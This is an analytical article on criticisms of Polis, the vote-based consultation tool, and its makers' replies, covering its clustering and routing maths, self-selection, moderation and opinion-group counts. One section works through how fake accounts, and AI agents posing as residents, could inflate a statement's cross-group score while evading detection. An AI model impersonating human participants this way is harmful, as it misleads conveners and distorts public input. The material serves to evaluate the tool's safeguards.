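# Criticisms of Polis and the replies of Colin Megill and the Computational Democracy Project

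## How Polis works and what Megill claims for it

Polis is an open-source online tool for finding out what a large group of people thinks about a question. Participants vote on short statements, many written by other participants, and software groups the voters by how they voted. Colin Megill, a technology designer, founded Polis with Christopher Small and Michael Bjorkegren. A US nonprofit, the Computational Democracy Project (CompDem), maintains the software and runs the main website, pol.is. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis consultations, reports that governments in Taiwan, Finland, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States have used Polis or one of its offshoots, as has the AI company Anthropic.

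Critics ask who takes part, what happens to disagreement and whether anyone acts on the results. They also ask whether voting on statements is deliberation, and the other objections depend on that one. Megill has answered some of these criticisms in his own name and some in papers he co-authored. Other replies, many of them unsigned, appear on CompDem's web pages and state the organisation's position, which may not be his.

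Megill has a background in social science. In an early profile, he told the technology news site GeekWire that the Arab Spring and the financial crisis had made him wonder how web technology could help large groups coordinate. Bjorkegren had been a software developer at Amazon and Small an analyst at a cancer research centre. Development began in 2012. The founders intended Polis for political leaders, but politicians were slow to adopt technology, and the early users worked in data science and market research or wanted something better than comment threads. Megill later advised OpenAI on ways to find public agreement on rules for AI, as Perrigo reported in the TIME article *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* (2024).

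In *Polis* (2021), Small, Bjorkegren, Megill and colleagues criticize voting in statistical terms. They describe a political party as a crude clustering of opinions across every issue at once, so voters who choose one often give up positions they care about. A ballot initiative, they say, isolates a single issue but allows only yes or no.

### One participant's conversation

Suppose a town council asks residents what to do with the market square, which is now a car park. CompDem calls such a consultation a conversation, and the council is its convener. The council writes a few seed statements, so that the first participants have something to vote on, and sends out a link.

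Marta opens it and sees a card with one statement, "Close the square to cars on Saturdays." Under it are buttons for agree, disagree and pass, and a count of the statements that remain. She agrees, and a routing rule selects the next card. Some early cards may state facts about the voter, such as "I own a car", which help the council interpret the groups later.

After a dozen cards, Marta notices that nobody has mentioned buses. She types "Bring the bus stop back to the square" in a box below the card, which has a limit of 140 characters. Under strict moderation, the council has to approve her statement before anyone sees it. Otherwise it can appear at once, and the council may remove it later.

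Marta cannot reply to the man who wrote that parking should stay free, but she can vote against his statement and write her own. He will not see hers if he has already left and does not come back. She can stop whenever she likes, but the method in the 2021 paper leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

### From votes to opinion groups

The software stores the votes in a matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. A blank means that the participant never voted on the statement. One corner of the town's matrix might look like this:

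| | Close the square to cars on Saturdays | Parking should stay free | The square needs more shade | Traders should pay less rent in winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Jonas | +1 | −1 | | +1 |
| Ines | −1 | +1 | +1 | |
| Tariq | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The software fills each blank with the average vote on that statement. Jonas never voted on shade, but everyone who voted on it agreed, so his blank becomes +1.

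With 100 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 100 dimensions, too many to draw. Principal component analysis reduces this space to a two-dimensional map. It finds the direction along which participants differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. In the town, the first direction would run from Marta and Jonas to Ines and Tariq, because closing the square and free parking divide the four in the same way. Shade would not affect this direction. The map can leave out a great deal. In the paper's main example, a Taiwanese consultation on Uber, the two directions captured 22 and 6.2 per cent of the variance, so the map left out more than 70 per cent.

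People who vote on few statements have rows full of averages, so they land near the middle. The software corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements moves twice as far out. Small and colleagues call their handling of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc" and say that routing breaks the assumption behind it.

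Polis then sorts participants into opinion groups using k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means places a few centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its people, and repeats until the centres stop moving. The software tries several numbers of groups and favours the one that gives the tightest and best-separated clusters.

The last step is a search for statements that all the groups support. For each group $g$ and statement $c$, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees:

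$$P(g,c)=\frac{1+\text{agree votes in } g}{2+\text{all votes in } g}$$

It then multiplies these estimates across the groups. Suppose 60 people from one group and 40 from another vote on two statements, and each statement gets 62 agree votes. The first gets 58 from the larger group and 4 from the smaller, so its score is 0.95 × 0.12, or about 0.11. The second gets 38 and 24, so its score is 0.63 × 0.60, or about 0.37. A simple majority count would rank the two equally, but this measure favours the statement with support in both groups. The paper presents the measure as protection against a tyranny of the majority.

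None of these steps uses the meaning of the statements. Small and colleagues consider this an advantage because the system worked in Traditional Chinese without adaptation.

### The makers' case

The 2021 paper places Polis between two older methods. Surveys with fixed questions give results that researchers can count and generalise, but the researchers decide in advance what to ask. Focus groups let people use their own words, but the results are hard to generalise. Polis is meant to combine open questions with quantitative results.

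The most persuasive part of this is about who sets the agenda. A pollster who asks the town only about banning cars won't hear about Marta's bus stop. In the Uber consultation, people who disagreed over whether Uber already faced enough regulation still agreed on fair rules and insurance. Small and colleagues argue that a conventional poll could easily have missed this agreement. They want to shift the power to set the agenda from a consultation's organizers to its participants.

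Polis shifts only some of that power. The convener still writes the seed statements and moderates the rest, and most participants write nothing. The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* estimates roughly ten voters for every commenter, and in the Uber case about 100 of nearly 2,000 people wrote statements. CompDem considers this a merit, because voting lets people take a position without having to put it into words.

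Participants don't have to vote on every statement. One resident can vote for three minutes and another can spend an evening on hundreds of statements, so a conversation can hold far more statements than any one person would vote on. This also helps it grow. According to the Computational Democracy Project's unsigned *Scale* page, 100,000 people can take part as effectively as 100. The number of statements is more tightly limited, because 10,000 of them would leave the vote matrix mostly empty.

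Polis has no reply button. Small and colleagues say they left out threads on purpose because threads let individuals pull a discussion off topic. CompDem adds in its FAQ that a troll cannot provoke other participants by replying to them, which follows from the design. Participants can still submit abusive statements, so CompDem also tells conveners in the FAQ to moderate.

Megill and his co-authors hypothesised that people would make progress on deadlocked issues if they could see the opinion groups and the common ground in real time. They say in their paper that Polis has proved able to build shared understanding, but their evidence is thin. They describe the Uber consultation closely without comparing Polis to any other method. All five worked for CompDem or the associated company, and they acknowledge that no study had yet measured how the visualisation affects behaviour.

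### Survey or deliberation?

Political theorists usually take deliberation to require that people give one another reasons. Marta and her neighbour never hear each other's reasons, hers for wanting the bus and his for wanting free parking. Connor (2026) bases a critique on this lack of exchange in *Computing consensus*, a peer-reviewed article in linguistic anthropology. She argues that Polis's developers have redefined consensus from something people achieve by talking to a pattern that a computer finds in votes.

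Connor cites Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city. His group tried Polis once and gave it up. He told her that the software had reported consensus among statements with "no substantive connections", and he believes that consensus comes only from physical discussion. One disappointed convener is weak evidence about a tool, and Connor found no other public critic who made the same complaint. But the way Polis works supports his point about unconnected statements. Polis doesn't use the meaning of the statements at any step, so the popular ones need not add up to a position. The town could learn that everybody wants shade, lower rents and a bus stop without getting any closer to a decision about the cars.

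CompDem did not respond when Connor tried to contact it. Megill had already faced a version of the question at a 2022 conference at Bard College, where the journalist Steven Mazie assumed that a conversation requires a response in words. According to Connor, the developers call the exchange a conversation precisely because it has no replies or threads, which explains the label but does not answer the objection.

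A better defence draws on *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), which classes Polis among "collective dialogue systems", where participants can contribute after considering what others have contributed. Marta wrote about buses because she had read a dozen statements that left them out, which is a limited form of exchange. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) accept that tools of this kind can give a public a picture of itself that it recognises, but find that few of these tools invite participants to reflect on their positions.

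Polis differs most from the deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin designed. Organisers question a representative sample, give its members information and time to argue in small groups, then question them again. Participants often change their policy preferences significantly and learn more about the issue, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), which describes a Stanford platform for holding such discussions online. A Polis conversation has no discussion stage, so organisers cannot compare participants' views before and after one.

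Some conveners add a deliberation stage themselves. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a 2024 consultation on AI regulation by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project for public participation in lawmaking. In that consultation, 104 people voted on Polis and 44 attended a workshop in Taipei, in a format where participants vote on the divisive statements, discuss them and vote again. Ovadya (2023), in *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems*, similarly treats Polis as a complement to deeper deliberation, or a substitute where nothing deeper is possible.

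CompDem describes Polis in several different ways. Liz Barry, its head of partnerships, comes close to conceding the objection in her guide *Integrating Polis with Citizens Assemblies*. She separates listening at scale from in-person deliberation, calls Polis a step in a process, and says that it cannot put a stamp of approval on a decision. The Computational Democracy Project's unsigned *Polis* page calls the tool a technology for survey research. Yet the paper that Megill co-signed has "Scaling Deliberation" in its subtitle, and the project's *Introduction* to its methods guide credits Polis with a power that "both depicts and produces the public will".

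The Computational Democracy Project (CompDem) has a page for objections, *Criticisms of the Methodology*, but it is a stub. It grants that observers have "reasonably asked" whether Polis surveys a population or develops consensus, and that either answer opens the method to criticism, especially because participants may see full or partial results while they are still taking part. It links to a study and says that CompDem looks forward to discussing how opinions form socially, but leaves the question open.

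The question matters because the two jobs have different requirements. A survey is used to draw conclusions about people who did not take part, so it needs a sample that resembles the population and answers that people gave independently. If 62 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen residents agree with a statement, the figure for the whole town is probably within about three points of that, but this margin does not apply to 33,000 volunteers. Lerman (2026) points out in *Toward a Framework & Evidence for Innovation in Co-Governance* that a larger open invitation does not guarantee a representative cross-section. CompDem's FAQ says that Polis can sample a population of any size, but only "with random sampling". Marta's answers may also not be independent if she can see where the groups stand before she votes.

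A tool for finding agreement can work without a representative sample and even when participants see the opinion map as they vote, as Polis intends. If taxi drivers and Uber drivers accept the same insurance rule, that agreement is useful even when neither group is a fair sample of its trade. But somebody with power must have committed to taking the result seriously. The agenda must also be fair, because a convener who writes the seed statements and screens the rest can keep awkward ones out. Small and colleagues concede that the platform relies on "benevolent moderators".

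In practice, people tend to read Polis results as a survey. Gelauff finds that facilitators' reports, press coverage and academic papers routinely present the opinion groups as a finding about a public. If the town council announces that most residents want the cars gone, it has to show who voted. To claim that drivers and shopkeepers both accept a car-free Saturday, it has to show who chose the statements and what will happen on Saturday. A convener who promises both to depict the public will and to produce it has to show all three.

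## Who takes part: self-selection, repeat voting and fake accounts

If the town council posts its link online, it hears from the residents who saw the link and cared enough to click. This is self-selection, and it means that a percentage in a Polis report need not resemble the opinion of the town. Suppose a share $p$ of residents would agree with a statement. People who would agree take part at rate $r_1$, and everyone else takes part at rate $r_0$. Polis will then report

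$$\hat p=\frac{p\,r_1}{p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_0}$$

Say the town has 50,000 residents and 40 per cent of them want the cars gone. If 3 per cent of those people take part but only 1 per cent of the others do, 600 supporters and 300 opponents vote, and reported support is 67 per cent. If the council doubles its advertising and both rates double, 1,200 supporters and 600 opponents vote, and reported support is still 67 per cent. The usual margin of error shrinks from about three points to about two, but the result remains 27 points too high.

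Nobody can correct the error from the votes alone, because it depends on the ratio of $r_1$ to $r_0$, which the votes do not contain. A result of 67 per cent could come from a town where 40 per cent agree and are three times as likely as everyone else to take part, or from one where 86 per cent agree and are a third as likely. Weighting by age or district helps only if, within each age group and district, participants think like non-participants.

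It follows, as Lerman warns, that extending an open invitation to more people does not guarantee a cross-section of the population, but some conveners assume it does. In its *Guide to Polis*, written for a month-long British conversation about water in autumn 2026, Extinction Rebellion told participants that a large turnout makes ideas "more representative of the wisdom of the crowd". It asked supporters to share the link with friends, family and allied groups. Thousands of extra votes gathered that way would probably come mostly from people who already sympathise with the movement.

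The score for agreement across groups is less affected by uneven turnout than the overall percentages, since it doesn't rise merely because twice as many people from one group take part. But applying it to all drivers still means assuming that those who took part resemble those who didn't, and a camp whose members never heard of the conversation won't appear as a group in the results.

### Who came to a conversation about AI

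In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to try out public input on AI. One team brought together the think tank Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team used Polis to ask people what the priorities for governing AI should be. The team had no recruitment budget and relied on a website, social media, direct emails and newsletters, including Effective Altruism London's.

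The international conversation drew 528 people from 52 countries, but 52 per cent of them were from the UK, about 65 per cent were men, and 52 per cent worked in or around AI. Of the 389 statements in the global agenda-setting exercise, 307 won at least 70 per cent agreement and 171 won at least 90 per cent. Some of that agreement may exist in the wider world and some may result from who took part, but it is impossible to tell from the votes how much comes from each.

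Devine and colleagues defend open recruitment with vTaiwan's principle of "voices in the room". When vTaiwan discussed Uber, it made sure that Uber drivers, taxi drivers, riders and policymakers were all present, but it did not need to include them in proportion to their numbers. This is a sound defence when the aim is to find agreement between known parties. It is harder to apply to AI, which affects almost everyone, and where no one has a list of parties to check that all are present.

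The team also claimed more than its own defence supports when it concluded that "a significant proportion of the general public" wants to take part in AI governance. It based this on reaching over 1,000 people by word of mouth, but people who accept an invitation to discuss the subject cannot show how many others would have accepted. The report does list representative samples among the groups a full process should include.

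### Random samples, panels and lotteries

The published replies on self-selection come from CompDem's unsigned pages and Barry's signed guide, not from Megill. The CompDem FAQ is right to make random sampling a condition, but it leaves the hard part to the convener, who decides who hears about the link that Polis supplies. The FAQ's example of scale is a German conversation with over 33,000 participants. Gelauff records that these were early supporters of Aufstehen, a left-wing movement that was asking them what it should stand for, so they were not a random sample of Germans.

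Random sampling takes far more work than sharing a link. Pew Research Center (2020) surveyed 11,001 US adults from a panel it recruits by drawing home addresses at random, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. It then weighted the answers to match the population on gender, race, education, party and other characteristics.

Smith, O'Brien and colleagues (2020), in *Polis & the Political Process*, report what they call the first use of Polis anywhere with a nationally representative sample. The British think tank Demos and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, wanted to know what people thought of political campaigns that use personal data. They recruited participants through Dynata, a market research firm, with targets for age, region, gender and social class. Over one week in June 2020, 1,215 people took part. The 997 who completed the process formed the sample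 for analysis and cast 33,714 votes.

The researchers used an identifier to link each voter to a short demographic survey, so they could weight the results and say who was in each opinion group. The largest group, at 38 per cent, wanted stricter rules and was mostly middle class. A second, at 35 per cent, distrusted both politicians and regulators and was more working class than the sample as a whole. The third, at 18 per cent, chose "pass" for nearly a third of its votes, and about half of its members were under 35. The remaining 9 per cent did not fall into any group.

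The sample also included people who didn't care about the subject. Almost one in three agreed with the statement "I have no strong views on this subject", and an open invitation would have missed most of them. Including them lowered the quality of the submissions. Of the 659 statements participants submitted, 52 per cent were gibberish or irrelevant ("this is boring"). Moderators could remove these statements, but nobody filtered out careless votes.

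A panel with quotas is not a random sample. It matches the country on the characteristics the researchers chose, but its members may differ from other people in ways nobody measured. Dynata also recruited younger people first, so they were less likely to vote on later statements, and the researchers did not reweight each statement separately. Wording affected the results too. About 56 per cent wanted less red tape stopping politicians from saying and doing what their voters want, yet 58 per cent opposed letting politicians say what they like.

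The accepted statements were less representative than the voters. Working-class and middle-class participants submitted constructive statements at almost the same rate, 25 and 24 per 100 people, but moderators accepted 1.9 per 100 from the working class and 3.6 from the middle class. Smith and colleagues suggest that the order of recruitment affected which statements were accepted, and they do not rule out prejudice among the moderators.

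The Computational Democracy Project (CompDem) presents Demos's study as a success. Its page *DEMOS pairs Polis with nationwide representative sampling* reprints, without comment, a passage in which Demos says that its method lets responses reflect the public at large "rather than a self-selecting sample". If CompDem agrees with the passage, it agrees with the critics that conversations that recruit by open link draw self-selecting samples. Anthropic later also used representative sampling, with about 1,000 US adults.

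As another remedy, Barry suggests in her guide combining Polis with a citizens' assembly whose members are chosen by lottery. She proposes six ways to do this. Before the assembly, Polis can help choose the topic, improve its framing, or identify opinion groups that organisers use as a criterion for selecting members. During the assembly, it can show members what the wider public thinks, bring in suggestions from outside, or collect reactions to a draft. Austria's climate assembly used it for this last purpose, putting preliminary proposals to thousands of people before finishing its recommendations.

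Self-selection does least harm in the Austrian arrangement, because volunteers comment and the assembly's members decide. It could do more harm when opinion groups help determine who gets a seat. If shopkeepers never join the Polis conversation, no group represents them and the new criterion reserves no place for their view. Barry also suggests that Polis participants could opt in to the lottery, which would fill the pool with people who had already volunteered once. Under the fifth strategy, however, she advises organisers to consider paying for a representative sample "to fully avoid self-selection bias". Lotteries don't remove the problem entirely. A literature review in the Demos report lists unrepresentative samples and high drop-out among the known weaknesses of assemblies.

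The Computational Democracy Project replies in *Gaming Polis* that a crowd from one opinion camp is "extremely valuable" and does not count as gaming. The convener may know less about the camp than they think, and its members may never have encountered other people's opinions. Its *Extremism* adds that supposedly extreme participants produce a lot of data and tend to agree with many other statements, though it gives no figures.

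CompDem's argument is right for a council that wants to understand angry drivers, because a hundred of them will reveal more about their reasons and disagreements than five would. But having that many also makes the overall percentages useless as an estimate of the town's opinion, and CompDem's argument does not address that use.

### One person, many votes

Polis does not ensure that each participant is a real person who votes only once. When login is off, it recognises a returning participant by a cookie, a small file in the browser, so someone who votes on a phone and then on a laptop counts as two people. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges on its *Identity* page that an anonymous participant who uses private browser windows could vote "an unlimited amount of times".

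CompDem accepts the risk of repeat voting and fake accounts in exchange for more votes. By default, people can vote without logging in and need an account only to write statements. The method needs a well-filled vote matrix, and every extra step before the first statement loses some voters. This trade-off is reasonable for a workshop or a members' group, where nobody has much reason to cheat. It becomes harder to justify as the stakes rise, because people have more reason to fake a result that affects a law or a budget.

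agoracitizen.network, in *What we think about Polis*, draws a harsher conclusion. It says that Polis is open to Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many identities, and that this keeps the tool from growing beyond trusted communities. The critic is building its own platform with its own identity checks, so it has an interest in the verdict. But CompDem's admission about private windows supports the first half of it.

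Suppose Marta's statement about the bus stop has 79 votes, close to the median that Gelauff found per statement, and 43 of them, or 54 per cent, are agree votes. If someone who wants the bus back opens 20 private windows and adds 20 agree votes, the statement then has 63 agree votes out of 99, or 64 per cent.

Because the cross-group score rewards support from both groups, a cleverer attacker would impersonate the group that supports the statement less. Suppose 33 of the 45 voters in the car-free group agree with the statement about the bus, as do 10 of the 34 drivers. Its cross-group score is 0.72 × 0.31, or about 0.22. If the 20 fake voters agree with the statement and answer like the car-free group on everything else, the score rises only to about 0.25. If they agree with it but otherwise answer like drivers, the score rises to 0.40.

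The attack takes more than 20 clicks, because each fake voter has to vote on at least seven statements to enter a group, and routing determines when the bus statement comes up. Doing this by hand might take an evening.

According to CompDem, many ways of gaming Polis "would be trivial to detect in the underlying data". This is plausible for a careless attack. The exported data include the time of each vote and a number for each voter, so an analyst could spot 20 newcomers who arrive one after another at two in the morning and vote identically. Server logs might also show that they shared an internet address. But a convener who protects privacy may not keep those logs for long. Extinction Rebellion keeps addresses for only five days, to guard against spammers, but its water conversation lasted a month.

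A patient attacker would be much harder to detect. Twenty fake identities spread over two weeks, on several networks and with varied answers, would look like 20 residents. Real people can also be mistaken for fake accounts. A neighbourhood group that emails its members produces a sudden burst of similar votes, so timing alone cannot distinguish a campaign from fraud. In the Aufstehen conversation, 26 per cent of the responses came in the first 24 hours.

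CompDem declines to describe its detection methods because details would speed up an arms race. It says that most organisations don't need to worry about gaming, and invites large ones with concerns to discuss countermeasures privately. Keeping some detection rules secret is sensible, but the page also omits how many conversations CompDem has checked and how many looked suspicious, which it could report without helping an attacker.

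Public evidence of real attacks is scarce. Gelauff dropped two conversations from a collection of 271 over concerns about vote integrity, without describing what was wrong, and notes that one person can be counted as several participants. The small number is only mildly reassuring, because the attacks most likely to succeed are also the hardest to detect.

### What the safeguards cost

A convener can make repeat voting harder. The Computational Democracy Project's *Configuration Scenarios* and *Single Use URLs* describe some of what this requires in practice, and the identity page covers the rest.

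| Safeguard | What it does | Cost in turnout and effort | Cost in anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social login | Ties voters to Facebook or Twitter accounts, which slows the creation of fake ones | Shuts out people who have no account or won't use it | Social media icons can appear on the opinion map |
| Single-use links | Admit only people on the convener's list | Only a technical administrator can create them | The convener knows whom it invited, but not how each person voted |
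| Convener's own identifier | Connects each participant to an existing record | The convener must embed Polis in a web page, and may have to merge duplicate records | The convener can link votes to a named person |

CompDem does not say how many votes would be lost by requiring a login or using a closed list, so a convener cannot weigh the trade-off in advance. Parts of the identity page date from July 2020, and the options may have changed since.

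Single-use links work well with random sampling. The council could draw addresses at random and post each household a link, which would prevent much of the self-selection and most of the repeat voting. People could still ignore the letter, and the council would have to pay for postage. Marta could take part only if her address was drawn, so the council might never hear her idea about the bus.

### AI systems as participants

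None of these safeguards shows whether a voter is human. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* warns that small groups could use realistic bots and AI agents to dominate a discussion or create the illusion of a majority. Polis provides little evidence for detecting them, because most participants only vote and the statements are short. An AI agent could read each statement and vote as a consistent, imaginary resident would, avoiding the identical voting records that expose a crude attack.

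Paid panels may be vulnerable too. Demos offered participants a small sum, and many of them typed nonsense. Today a bored participant could have an AI system write sensible statements instead, and moderators would have no reason to reject them. The panel would still have the right mix of ages and regions, but some of the opinions recorded would not be the participants' own.

CompDem's page on gaming mentions botnets and targeted attacks, but neither it nor CompDem's page on identity covers AI systems that pose as human participants. The paper that Megill co-signed dates from 2021, before chatbots that could do this were in wide public use.

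*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* discusses personhood credentials as a remedy. A government or another trusted body would issue each person a digital credential, and a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof would let holders prove they have one without revealing who they are. If each person could get only one, and Polis accepted one participant per credential, the council could stop repeat voting without learning anybody's name. Credential holders could still let an AI system vote in their place.

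## What happens to disagreement: statements, opinion groups and AI summaries

Even if every participant is a real resident who votes once, residents can vote only on the statements that reach them, which invites the objection that Polis is a questionnaire with a fixed list. Polis is designed to let participants add statements, but the convener can reject additions or stop accepting them, and nobody can edit a statement after submitting it. If Marta wants the square closed on Saturdays only in summer, she can't add "in summer" to an existing statement about closing it on Saturdays. She can vote for a statement she only partly agrees with, pass, or write her own version and hope that others see it.

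Gelauff's study, published in August 2026, offers the best evidence of how conveners use this control. No public index of Polis conversations exists, so Gelauff searched the web for mentions of them and downloaded the voting records that conveners had made public. From the resulting 271 conversations, Gelauff excluded those with fewer than 100 voters, no clear start and end, or other defects, leaving 119 with 6.9 million votes. The sample is skewed towards conveners who publish their data, and a single Slovak organisation ran 22 of the 119.

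### Who decides what people vote on

The median convener wrote 23 seed statements before the conversation opened. In the median conversation, seed statements made up about 18 per cent of the final list. In 61 per cent of conversations, the convener also added statements after it opened. Some of these closely resemble participants' earlier statements, probably because conveners can fix a typo only by rejecting the original and submitting a corrected copy.

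Of the 115 conversations with a known moderation policy, 59 used strict moderation. Conveners reject many statements under either policy. Gelauff could classify 112 conversations by how much of the statement list people got through. Participants in those conversations submitted 37,366 statements, and conveners rejected 45 per cent of them. A few very large conversations dominate that total, and the typical convener rejected a smaller share. Participants never learn whether the convener accepted their statement.

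Critics may ask whether conveners reject dissent or just unclear and irrelevant statements. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that already had at least ten votes with others from the same conversation that had as many votes. Agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower for the rejected statements, mostly because more people passed, and disagreement was not significantly higher. This suggests that conveners were mainly removing statements that people found unclear or irrelevant. However, the comparison can't include statements that conveners rejected before anyone saw them, and under strict moderation an awkward statement would be rejected at that stage.

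On its moderation page, the Computational Democracy Project defends moderation as a way to save participants' time, because a thousand people might otherwise each have to choose "pass" on a line of gibberish. According to the page, Polis works without moderation, but strict moderation is the default. On its page about extremism, the organisation tells conveners not to remove views merely because they seem extreme.

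Megill went further in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023), a paper mostly about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. He is the last of its nine authors, six of whom worked for CompDem and three for Anthropic. They report having seen moderators remove "perfectly reasonable positions" that challenged the framing of the question. They also admit that seed statements can have an outsized influence, and that moderators who look for duplicates may silence people who phrase things in unfamiliar ways. They now argued that moderators should remove only abuse and leave the rest to routing. This concedes most of the objection, but it relies on routing to handle duplicates, which it could not yet do.

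An open list has its own drawback, which is that participants vote on a smaller share of the statements. Gelauff compares 48 conversations in which participants could get through most of the list with 64 open-ended ones. In a first session, the median participant voted on 93 per cent of the available statements in the shorter conversations and 15 per cent in the open-ended ones. Participants put in almost the same effort, with 33 votes in the shorter conversations and 27 in the open-ended ones, over about four minutes. The council therefore has to choose between a short list, where nearly everyone judges the same statements but Marta's bus stop may be missing, and a long list, where the bus stop is included but most residents never see it.

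The Computational Democracy Project (CompDem) has two answers. In *Sparse Matrix*, it accepts that many participants will not see many statements, but says that its algorithms can still find patterns in the votes. In *Closing Commenting Early*, it suggests that conveners stop accepting statements before voting ends, so that late ones don't finish with only a handful of votes. The first answer works for sorting people into groups, since a few dozen votes can show whom a participant resembles, but it does little for a statement that hardly anyone has voted on.

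### Which statement comes next

When people see only a fraction of the list, routing decides which fraction. Gelauff took the rule from the source code, and it matches the one in the 2021 paper. For a statement with $A$ agree votes, $P$ passes and $S$ votes in total,

$$\text{priority}=\left[a\,(1-p)\,(1+E)\left(1+8\cdot 2^{-S/5}\right)\right]^2$$

$$a=\frac{A+1}{S+2},\qquad p=\frac{P+1}{S+2}$$

Here $a$ and $p$ estimate the shares of agree votes and passes. $E$, the statement's extremity, is its distance from the centre of the opinion map, which is large when the statement separates people. The last factor raises the priority of new statements, starting at 9 and falling to 3 after ten votes. The software then draws the next statement at random, with probability proportional to priority.

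Suppose ten residents have all agreed with "Plant more trees" and ten have all disagreed with "Sell the square to a developer". If both statements have the same extremity, their priorities differ only in $a$, which is 11/12 for the trees and 1/12 for the sale. The ratio is 11, and squaring it makes the tree statement 121 times as likely to be shown next. If the votes are still unanimous after 30 on each statement, it is 961 times as likely.

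Early passes lower a statement's priority even more. If the first three people pass on Marta's statement, its priority is 1/256 of what it would be if all three had agreed, again at equal extremity. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* explains that passes suggest unclear or irrelevant wording, but mentions a discussion about whether expert statements also attract passes because they use technical language.

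The Computational Democracy Project says in its FAQ and in *Semi Randomly* that routing favours divisive statements because they help to form groups. But on the routing page it also lists a statement's likelihood of fostering consensus as a reason to show it. Small and colleagues had already written in 2021 that the agreement term "boosts consensus". The makers therefore disclosed the rule, but a convener who reads only the FAQ will misunderstand it. The formula favours both popular and divisive statements, and works against statements that most people reject.

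That is a loss, because shared rejection is useful too. The FAQ recommends looking at what all the groups "supported or rejected". If drivers and pedestrians both oppose selling the square, the council should know, but the proposal to sell it will get few votes because of routing.

Routing doesn't directly distort the vote percentages on a given statement. Small and colleagues explain in the 2023 paper that, at any moment, everyone has the same odds of getting a particular statement, so the software doesn't choose a statement's voters by their views. But routing changes how many votes each statement gets and how the conversation looks to participants. Marta sees a stream of statements that other people liked, which may affect what she writes.

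From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave every statement equal odds of being shown, so Polis favoured neither consensus nor division. CompDem's routing page does not mention the bug. Gelauff points out that it created a natural experiment, because if agreement was lower in conversations from that period, routing had probably been raising it. Nobody has yet published the comparison.

### Does agreement always emerge?

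CompDem says in its FAQ that 1,000 people could in theory split evenly on every statement, but that this never seems to happen. It says some statements always win the agreement of a majority, or of nearly everyone. Gelauff's data fit the claim. Of 21,432 statements with at least ten votes from people other than the statement's author, 81.7 per cent drew more agreement than disagreement.

This is weaker evidence of common ground than it sounds. As long as few people pass, almost any statement will get a majority on one side or the other. Participants also tend to write things they support and expect others to support. Among participants' accepted statements with at least seven votes, 84.2 per cent won majority agreement, compared with 70.1 per cent of the convener's opening seeds. Disagree votes made up 17 per cent of the votes on participants' statements and 29.4 per cent of those on the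 seeds. A conversation without seeds may therefore make the town seem more united than it is.

When someone submits a statement, Polis automatically records that they agree with it. A resident who writes "Ban cars from the whole town" to find out how many people object therefore counts as a supporter. Gelauff used authors' other votes to predict whether they agreed with their own statements, and predicted disagreement in 18.5 per cent of the cases with enough data. The method is rough, and many of those predictions may be wrong.

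Still, routing cannot explain all the agreement, because taxi drivers and Uber supporters agreed on insurance in Taiwan's Uber consultation, which took place before Polis had the routing rule. Moderators had cut nearly 200 statements to 98, but according to the 2021 paper they removed unclear, irrelevant and repeated ones. The agreement on insurance therefore looks real, but a high count of popular statements is not a measure of how united people are.

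### Two groups or more

The software also limits the number of opinion groups. It tries dividing participants into two, three, four or five groups, never one, and chooses the division with the best separation. It would therefore split a town into two groups even if everybody there thought much the same.

Votes arrive over days, and the software recalculates as they come in, starting each time from the previous map and group centres. It adopts a new number of groups only after that number has come out best in four recalculations in a row. Small and colleagues introduced this delay so that the number of groups participants see wouldn't keep changing.

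Gelauff recounted the groups from the final votes, using the same limits but ignoring the history:

| Opinion groups | Conversations as reported (114) | Conversations as recounted (112) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

The recount matched the reported number of groups in 70 of the 112 conversations where both were available. It found more groups in 33 and fewer in 9. So the history seems to account for some of the two-group results, but two is still the most common result without it. The minimum of two also contributes, because conversations with no real division are still split into at least two groups. Another likely reason is that one dispute often dominates the map, as it did with Uber, and dividing participants by their side in that dispute separates the groups most clearly.

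A council that announces "two camps" may be reporting a result that depends on the order in which people voted, though Gelauff does not claim that the recount is more correct. No one can check the original result from the published data, which contain only the final state. Gelauff tried to reconstruct the reported groups and could not.

The number of groups matters because a larger group can hide a smaller one's disagreement. Suppose the council proposes removing the parking bays beside the church. Of 60 residents in the car-free group, 50 agree. The other group has 30 shopkeepers, who agree by 28 to 2, and 10 disabled drivers, who disagree by 9 to 1. With two groups, the cross-group score is 0.82 × 0.71, or about 0.59, and the proposal looks like common ground. If the disabled drivers form their own group, the score is 0.82 × 0.91 × 0.17, or about 0.12. Multiplying by a third fraction automatically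 lowers the score somewhat, but most of the fall comes from the disabled drivers' low fraction, 0.17.

Neither Megill nor CompDem appears to have replied to the recount in public. Their general defence is in the 2021 paper, where Small and colleagues argue that every measurement of opinion, surveys included, reduces something complicated to a few dimensions, and that their way of choosing the number of groups is common practice. They also call their routing "somewhat ad hoc and heuristic". The argument is a fair defence of grouping people by their votes, but it doesn't justify reading the groups as the town's natural divisions, particularly when a recount so often gives a different number.

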